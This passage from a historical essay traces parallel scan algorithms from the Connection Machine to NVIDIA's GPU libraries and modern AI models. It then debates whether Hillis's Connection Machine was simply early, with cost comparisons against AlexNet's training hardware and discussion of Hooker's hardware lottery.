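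### From the Connection Machine to NVIDIA's libraries

The first scan for CUDA appeared in 2007, in a book that NVIDIA produced for graphics programmers. *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, by Harris, Sengupta and Owens, began with Hillis and Steele's method and then replaced it with Blelloch's to avoid the extra additions, citing both.

Harris and colleagues also seem to have copied a misprint from Hillis and Steele, whose printed code lets position *k* take part in round *j* only when *k* ≥ 2^*j*. This test contradicts Hillis and Steele's own count of the processors at work in each round, and it would leave the second total in the example above at 1 instead of 4. Harris and colleagues' outline of the algorithm has the same wrong test, although their CUDA program has the right one. The shared mistake is good evidence of copying and is consistent with the citation.

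The method had to be adapted for GPUs. The Connection Machine's processors ran in lockstep, so they could safely overwrite their numbers in place. On a GPU, one warp may overwrite a number before another has read it. Harris and colleagues therefore kept two copies of the array, reading from one and writing to the other. Their final version, based on Blelloch's method, ran up to twenty times as fast as a serial scan on a CPU. It was also up to seven times as fast as a version for the same GPU that used the graphics API OpenGL and had to send every intermediate result to off-chip memory.

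Some of the researchers who worked on GPU scans came from the stream-processing projects. Daniel Horn, a co-author of the 2004 Brook paper, published the first GPU scan in 2005, and Harris and colleagues described it as a demonstration of Hillis and Steele's algorithm. Horn used it to select the wanted items from a stream and pack them together. The GPUs of the time could not write to computed addresses, so he replaced the final move with a search that took a logarithmic number of steps. John Owens, who co-wrote the 2007 chapter, had worked on Imagine as a doctoral student. Dally and Hanrahan's history is compatible with the Connection Machine's influence, because researchers trained in stream processing adopted algorithms from the Connection Machine.

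In *Scan Primitives for GPU Computing*, Sengupta, Harris and colleagues (2007) brought more of Blelloch's work to GPUs, including segmented scans and the sorting and sparse-matrix methods he had built on them, and thanked him for discussing it with them. They also reduced the split from two scans to one by using the subtraction shown above to find the odd numbers' destinations. On a GeForce 8800 GTX, a scan of about a million numbers took 0.79 milliseconds and a segmented scan took 2.61 milliseconds. Their radix sort took 165 milliseconds to sort four million 32-bit integers, compared with 572 milliseconds for a standard sorting routine on a CPU. Hillis and Steele had reported about 30 milliseconds for 65,536 integers of the same size, so a single graphics card sorted roughly twelve times as fast as a full-size Connection Machine.

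Their parallel quicksort was slow, taking about two seconds to sort the same four million integers, because it used too many instructions to keep track of its segments.

A year later, NVIDIA's researchers went back to Hillis and Steele for part of the job. Sengupta, Harris and Garland, in *Efficient Parallel Scan Algorithms for GPUs*, a 2008 report, pointed out that an instruction costs a warp the same whether one of its 32 threads is active or all of them are. Blelloch's method saves additions inside a warp but takes twice as many steps, so it is slower there. Their scan of a warp has five steps, which look like this in simplified form:

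```
if (lane >= 1)  x[i] = x[i-1]  + x[i];
if (lane >= 2)  x[i] = x[i-2]  + x[i];
if (lane >= 4)  x[i] = x[i-4]  + x[i];
if (lane >= 8)  x[i] = x[i-8]  + x[i];
if (lane >= 16) x[i] = x[i-16] + x[i];
```

Here `lane` is the thread's position in its warp. One warp then scans the totals of all the warps in a block, and every thread adds the total of the warps before its own. Separate kernels repeat the procedure across blocks. This method was 5 to 20 percent faster than the earlier up-sweep and down-sweep. The direct version of the segmented scan was up to 29 percent faster than its predecessor, and a second version gained another 6 to 10 percent. Hillis's comparison of a GPU to a little Connection Machine therefore matters in practice for small groups of items. A warp has a thread for every item, so the algorithm that suited the Connection Machine is again the better choice.

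By 2016, the speed of a GPU scan depended mainly on how much data it moved. Merrill and Garland's *Single-pass Parallel Prefix Scan with Decoupled Look-back* describes the scan in CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic parallel operations. Earlier GPU scans usually read the array twice, and some also wrote it twice. In CUB, each block of threads reads its piece once and publishes the piece's total. It then adds up the totals of earlier pieces, working backward until it reaches one whose complete running total is already available. On a Tesla K40, CUB scanned 26.7 billion numbers a second, nearly as fast as the GPU copied them (26.8 billion). Thrust, another library for NVIDIA's GPUs, scanned 9.8 billion. CUB's scan of floating-point numbers may give slightly different results from run to run because the order of the additions depends on timing.

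This look-back method reflects the concern with memory traffic that Dally and Hanrahan trace through stream processing, and did not come from the Connection Machine. But within each block, CUB still scans warps with the kind of algorithm that Hillis and Steele described.

The scan predates Thinking Machines. Kenneth Iverson's APL had it, and Hillis and Steele said that most of the algorithms in their article were not new. Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel prefix computation* (1980) described circuits that compute all the running totals in a logarithmic number of steps, and Jacob Schwartz described segmented scans the same year. Merrill and Garland match Hillis and Steele's method to a 1973 design by Peter Kogge and Harold Stone, and Blelloch's to an adding circuit that Richard Brent and H. T. Kung published in 1982. Sengupta, Harris and Garland cite an article on the ILLIAC IV alongside Hillis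 and Steele. The Connection Machine's programmers contributed the practice of treating the scan as a basic operation and building sorting, matrix arithmetic and much else on it. NVIDIA's researchers adopted that practice along with the algorithms.

### Scans in current AI models

Mamba, a design for language models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, depends on a scan. It belongs to a family called state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text, the state, and update it at each token (a word or part of a word). In simplified form, the update is

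*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *h*ₜ is the new state, *a*ₜ determines how much of the old state to keep, and *b*ₜ is what the new token adds. Two updates in a row, (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), have the same effect as the single update (*a*₁*a*₂, *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). Because updates combine in this way, a scan can compute all the states in parallel during training. Mamba's published code calls the scan in CUB and chooses the version with Hillis and Steele's pattern inside each warp.

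Later versions of Mamba use the scan less. Mamba-2 (2024) cuts the text into chunks and does most of the computation within each chunk by matrix multiplication, to use the GPU's matrix units. Only the state at the end of each chunk still has to pass to the next. Mamba-3 (2026) also works in chunks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, which it began releasing in December 2025, combine Mamba-2 layers with the attention layers of ordinary language models.

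Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, or experts, use scans to group the tokens. The GPU works best when all the tokens for one expert are next to each other in memory. Suppose eight experts receive 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6 and 3 tokens. The exclusive scan of these counts, 0 3 4 11 11 15 16 22, gives the position where each expert's tokens start. PyTorch's function for multiplying such groups of matrices takes running totals of the counts as an input. The scan needs far less computation than the multiplications that follow it, so its speed matters little to the model's overall speed.

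Choosing the next token can involve a longer scan, because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token whose total exceeds it, so 0.6 selects the second token. Top-p sampling, a common refinement, first sorts the tokens from most to least likely and uses another scan to find where the total passes a limit such as 0.9. It then discards the remaining tokens.

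Bartłomiej Wróblewski, Gioele Gottardo and Anastasios Zouzias of Huawei used matrix units to compute scans in *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025). Multiplying a row of numbers by a triangular matrix of ones gives the running totals, so 3 1 7 becomes 3 4 11. This takes far more arithmetic than a serial loop, but the matrix unit is fast enough to make it worthwhile. Hillis and Steele similarly accepted extra additions because they ran on processors that would otherwise have been idle. The researchers used their scans to build a radix sort and top-p sampling.

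## The argument that Hillis's idea had to wait for cheap parallel chips

Hillis could have been right about what AI needed even if GPUs owe their design to graphics. He made that case in his 2016 interview with Thiel. Thiel recalled that Hillis had once called the Connection Machine a sort of dead end, but Hillis now said that it was "ahead of its time" and that the technology "wasn't quite there".

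By Hillis's account, researchers in the early 1980s already had a theory of how to train neural networks with several layers, but their computers could only handle tiny ones. He suspected that size was the whole problem. Thinking Machines had demonstrations of a network recognising a hammer or a pair of pliers, though he admitted that they were "pretty crude". Data centres and graphics processors could later run networks "literally thousands of times faster" than the biggest Connection Machines could. There was also much more data by then, and the old algorithms worked.

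This was a judgement in hindsight. Hillis had opened the abstract of his 1985 thesis by predicting a thinking machine "Someday, perhaps soon".

### Neural networks on the Connection Machine

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. Back-propagation, the standard training method, compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly.

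Blelloch and Rosenberg (1987), in *Network learning on the connection machine*, described the first version of back-propagation for a computer with as many small processors as the Connection Machine. They used it to train NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. The machine could simulate networks with up to 16 million links, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer. Communication between the processors limited its speed more than arithmetic did. This could happen because one layout that programmers used for neural networks on the machine gave a separate processor to every unit and to each end of every link, so each value had to travel from one end of a link to the other.

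Two years later, a team at Thinking Machines found a layout that avoided most of this traffic. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues (1989), in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, gave each processor one column of the network: an input unit, the hidden unit above it, the output unit above that, and all the weights leading into the last two. Each processor multiplies its input value by a weight, adds the product to its hidden unit's total and passes the input value to its left-hand neighbour. With three processors and the inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, the rounds look like this, where w01 is the weight from input 1 to hidden unit 0:

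```
           processor 0    processor 1    processor 2
round 1    adds w00·a     adds w11·b     adds w22·c
round 2    adds w01·b     adds w12·c     adds w20·a
round 3    adds w02·c     adds w10·a     adds w21·b
```

After three rounds, every hidden unit has its full sum, and no value has moved further than the next processor. Communication took about a third of the time.

A CM-2 had far more processors than the network had columns, so the team ran many copies of the network, each on different training examples, and combined their weight changes. GPU clusters train in much the same way today. Every 32 copies shared one set of weights, and each processor stored one bit of each 32-bit weight.

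The test network had 256 inputs, 128 hidden units, 256 outputs and 65,536 weights. It learned to reproduce 64 letters and other characters, each drawn on a 16-by-16 pixel grid. On a machine with 4,096 processors, one pass through the 64 characters took 1.66 seconds, and training took about 400 passes, or eleven minutes. When the team then replaced 30 percent of the pixels with random values, the network restored most of the characters.

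That run adjusted 2.5 million weights a second. From it, Zhang and colleagues projected 40 million a second for a full CM-2, or 180 million connections a second if the network computed its output without learning. Their comparison table lists 180 million for the CM-2, 50 million for a Cray X-MP and 17 million for Warp, Carnegie Mellon's ten-processor systolic computer. But Warp's figure is for training, so it should be compared with the projected 40 million.

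### The cost of training AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, its five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The result persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580s, cards that NVIDIA sold for playing video games.

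Training made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Computing the output for one image takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training on it takes about three times as many operations. The total is roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the two cards averaged about a trillion a second, a third of their combined peak.

Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, gives the CM-1's price as $5 million. Gilliam, in a history of DARPA-funded parallel computers, gives the same price for 1987 and converts it to about $14 million in 2023 dollars. A full CM-2, with more memory and the floating-point accelerator, probably cost at least as much, so the table uses $5 million. The GTX 580 launched at $499 in 2010, but AlexNet needed a version with extra memory that cost somewhat more. For a current chip, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told CNBC in 2024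 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

| Hardware | Price, 2023 dollars | Operations a second | Type of figure | Dollars per billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CM-2 | 14 million | 5 billion | measured, multiplying matrices | 2.8 million |
| Two GTX 580s | 1,400 | 3.2 trillion | peak, 32-bit | 0.44 |
| Two GTX 580s | 1,400 | 1 trillion | estimated from AlexNet's training time | 1.40 |
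| One Blackwell B200 | 35,000 | 75 trillion | peak, 32-bit | 0.47 |
| One Blackwell B200 | 35,000 | 2,250 trillion | peak, 16-bit, in the matrix units | 0.016 |

At working speeds, arithmetic on the CM-2 had cost about two million times as much as it did on the game cards. Including $2,000 for a computer to put the cards in, the ratio is still nearly a million. A lower speed of 2.5 billion operations a second is also commonly given for the CM-2, and would double the ratio.

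Training AlexNet on a full CM-2 would have taken about three years at the machine's matrix-multiplication speed. It would have taken about sixty years at the training speed that Zhang and colleagues projected, which comes to at most 240 million operations a second. Two gaming GPUs were about 4,000 times as fast as that projected speed, so Hillis's "thousands of times" was accurate.

A B200 does no more ordinary 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than a gaming graphics card from 2010. It is better value for AI because its matrix units work with numbers that have fewer bits. AI companies also pay prices that few gamers would.

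### Why parallel chips became cheap

A chip costs a great deal to design and little to copy. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the cost of producing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million. Thinking Machines sold 125 computers in total, according to Gilliam. A cost of $50 million spread over that many machines is $400,000 each, while spread over a million gaming graphics cards it is $50 each. Chips cost less to design in the 1980s, but the design cost per machine still depended on how many machines were sold.

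The games market also happened to favor parallel chips. Players wanted more detailed pictures, and a GPU can compute pixels largely independently, so NVIDIA and its competitors could use each new generation of silicon to add arithmetic units. Gamers therefore funded twenty years of work on parallel hardware before researchers trained AlexNet on it.

In the early 1990s, the same economics worked against Thinking Machines, because the mass-market chips were the microprocessors in personal computers and workstations. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a custom design that starts out four times as fast loses its lead in four years, and its maker has to pay for the next version from few sales. Lisp workstations, which some customers used as the Connection Machine's front end, had already lost their advantage in the same way. According to a 1994 review of *The Brain Makers*, a history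 of the AI business, cheap Unix workstations came to run Lisp just as well.

Rival companies began to build supercomputers from smaller numbers of standard microprocessors, which were cheap and could run existing software. According to Taubes, Thinking Machines argued internally for 18 months before it did the same with the CM-5. The chips it had chosen were late, some machines shipped with an older generation, and the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when it was announced in 1991.

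GPUs avoided this problem partly because they were themselves a mass-market product. By the mid-2000s, ordinary processors had also stopped getting faster at the old rate because higher clock speeds made them too hot, so waiting a few years for a faster microprocessor was no longer better than using a parallel chip.

### Data and algorithms

Data and better algorithms were missing as well as cheap chips. Dally and Hanrahan name algorithms, data and computing power as the three ingredients of the deep learning boom. The CM-2 network learned from 64 characters, while AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers could hardly have collected before the web. AlexNet also used better methods. In one test by its creators, a network smaller than AlexNet learned about six times as fast when a simpler function replaced the usual one in each unit.

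Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that algorithms from 2019 could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computation. In theory, a full CM-2 with those algorithms and the ImageNet photographs would have needed between 24 days and 16 months to reach that accuracy, which some laboratories might have found acceptable. Hillis therefore overestimated the old algorithms when he suggested that they needed only faster machines and more data.

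The objection has grown stronger since. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training computation to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, so the term covers two of Dally and Hanrahan's three ingredients.

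But despite these gains, even a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take a full CM-2 about 60 million years. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers also need it to find better algorithms, because they have to train networks to test their ideas. The methods Hernandez and Brown studied came from seven years of such experiments. Without cheap chips, these algorithms would probably have come later too.

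### Whether the idea that succeeded was Hillis's

In 2016 Hillis said he had wanted a machine to simulate networks of neurons as well as semantic networks, the webs of labelled concepts described in his thesis. But his first description of the machine, in a 1981 memo, presented it as a way to handle knowledge stored in semantic networks. This approach belonged to symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among computers whose designs favoured the logic languages of the day and were "poorly suited" to neural networks.

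Given the speeds that Zhang and colleagues reported, "poorly suited" is too strong a description of the CM-2, at least by the standards of 1989. But the CM-2 depended on its added floating-point chips for this work. Dave Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on those chips and ignored the one-bit processors.

IBM's experimental GF11, a SIMD machine of the same period, had 566 processors, each with its own floating-point arithmetic, and a peak of 11 billion operations a second. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) trained NETtalk on it at 900 million connections a second with only 356 of the processors working. This is over twenty times the projected training speed of a full CM-2, though on a different network. The GF11 reached more than half the peak speed of its working processors, while the CM-2 would have reached about a twentieth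 of its speed on matrices. A single instruction stream therefore suited neural networks well, although tens of thousands of one-bit processors did not.

Hillis's answer on the symbolic side is his later return to semantic networks at Metaweb, a company that Google bought. He told Thiel that the resulting knowledge graph held hundreds of billions of facts and had become a big part of Google's search engine. This is a second case of an idea from the Connection Machine becoming practical once parallel computing was cheap. However, the knowledge graph ran in data centres, which Hillis compared to the CM-5, so it does not support the original design of one tiny processor per concept.

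### The company's mistakes

Taubes blames the company's failure on its managers rather than on cuts in science funding after the Cold War, the usual explanation. Howard Resnikov, an early research director, wanted a more flexible computer that could handle ordinary scientific and commercial problems. Hillis and his co-founder Sheryl Handler overruled him after a year of argument. The CM-1 could not run Fortran, the standard language for scientific computing, and had no floating-point hardware. Resnikov thought the decision set the company back three years in the wider market.

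DARPA hid the problem by subsidising the sale of about 24 machines. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue up to that point. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the arrangement in August 1991, and the government ended it. Revenue had reached about $65 million in 1990, but in 1992 the company lost $17 million. Handler had turned down mergers and a stock market listing while business was good. She had also signed a ten-year lease at about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 across the street. By 1994 Sun and IBM were interested in a partnership but did not want to take on the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

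Hillis conceded to Thiel that he was "a bad business person" who made many stupid mistakes. He said that if he had known a quarter of what he knew by then, he could have kept the company going until the web and parallel computing took off. Thinking Machines was already working on a web server, but investors did not know what the web was.

He may be right about the company's survival, but a better-run Thinking Machines would still have had to sell computers made of standard microprocessors. Two rivals with different managers also stopped making computers, Kendall Square Research in 1994 and MasPar in 1996. Timing was also part of the reason Thinking Machines depended on DARPA. Few AI laboratories could pay $5 million for a computer, and only about a tenth of the machines the company sold went to commercial customers. Bad management explains why the company failed in 1994 rather than later,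 but not why neural networks stayed small everywhere else for another fifteen years.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker makes a similar argument but gives luck a larger role. An idea wins the "hardware lottery", she writes, when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had back-propagation and the type of network used in AlexNet by the end of the 1980s, but on ordinary processors, large networks were limited by the bottleneck between processor and memory that Hillis had described in 1985. Specialised machines had no consumer market to sustain them. Researchers later used video game chips for neural networks, a purpose the chips' designers had not imagined, and Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke".

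Hillis's version suggests that parallel chips were bound to become cheap and that he was simply early. Hooker's suggests that neural networks might have gone without suitable hardware for much longer if the entertainment industry had been different. Her account fits the games market better, since people who bought graphics cards in 2000 weren't trying to help AI. But chip makers had to turn to parallel designs anyway once ordinary processors stopped getting faster, so demand from games may have affected when cheap parallel chips arrived more than whether they did.

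Other researchers have qualified her argument. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) accepts that hardware affects which ideas win but adds that the choice of standard tests does too. AlexNet, for example, needed ImageNet to show its superiority as well as GPUs to run on. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape hardware, by writing software for chips that do not yet exist and so creating a market for them. NVIDIA's matrix units are an example of research influencing hardware, since the company added them after neural networks had succeeded. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the hardware lottery also has a benefit, because it concentrates effort on methods that current machines can run.

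Hooker worries about ideas that fail because they don't suit the available hardware. Her example is the capsule network, an alternative image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. She admits it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. For neural networks, the machines of the 1980s provide a partial test. The GF11 already had a suitable design in 1989, with hundreds of floating-point processors sharing one instruction stream, but even at peak speed it would have needed more than a year to train AlexNet. Researchers at the time lacked cheap parallel hardware more than they lacked a suitable design for it.
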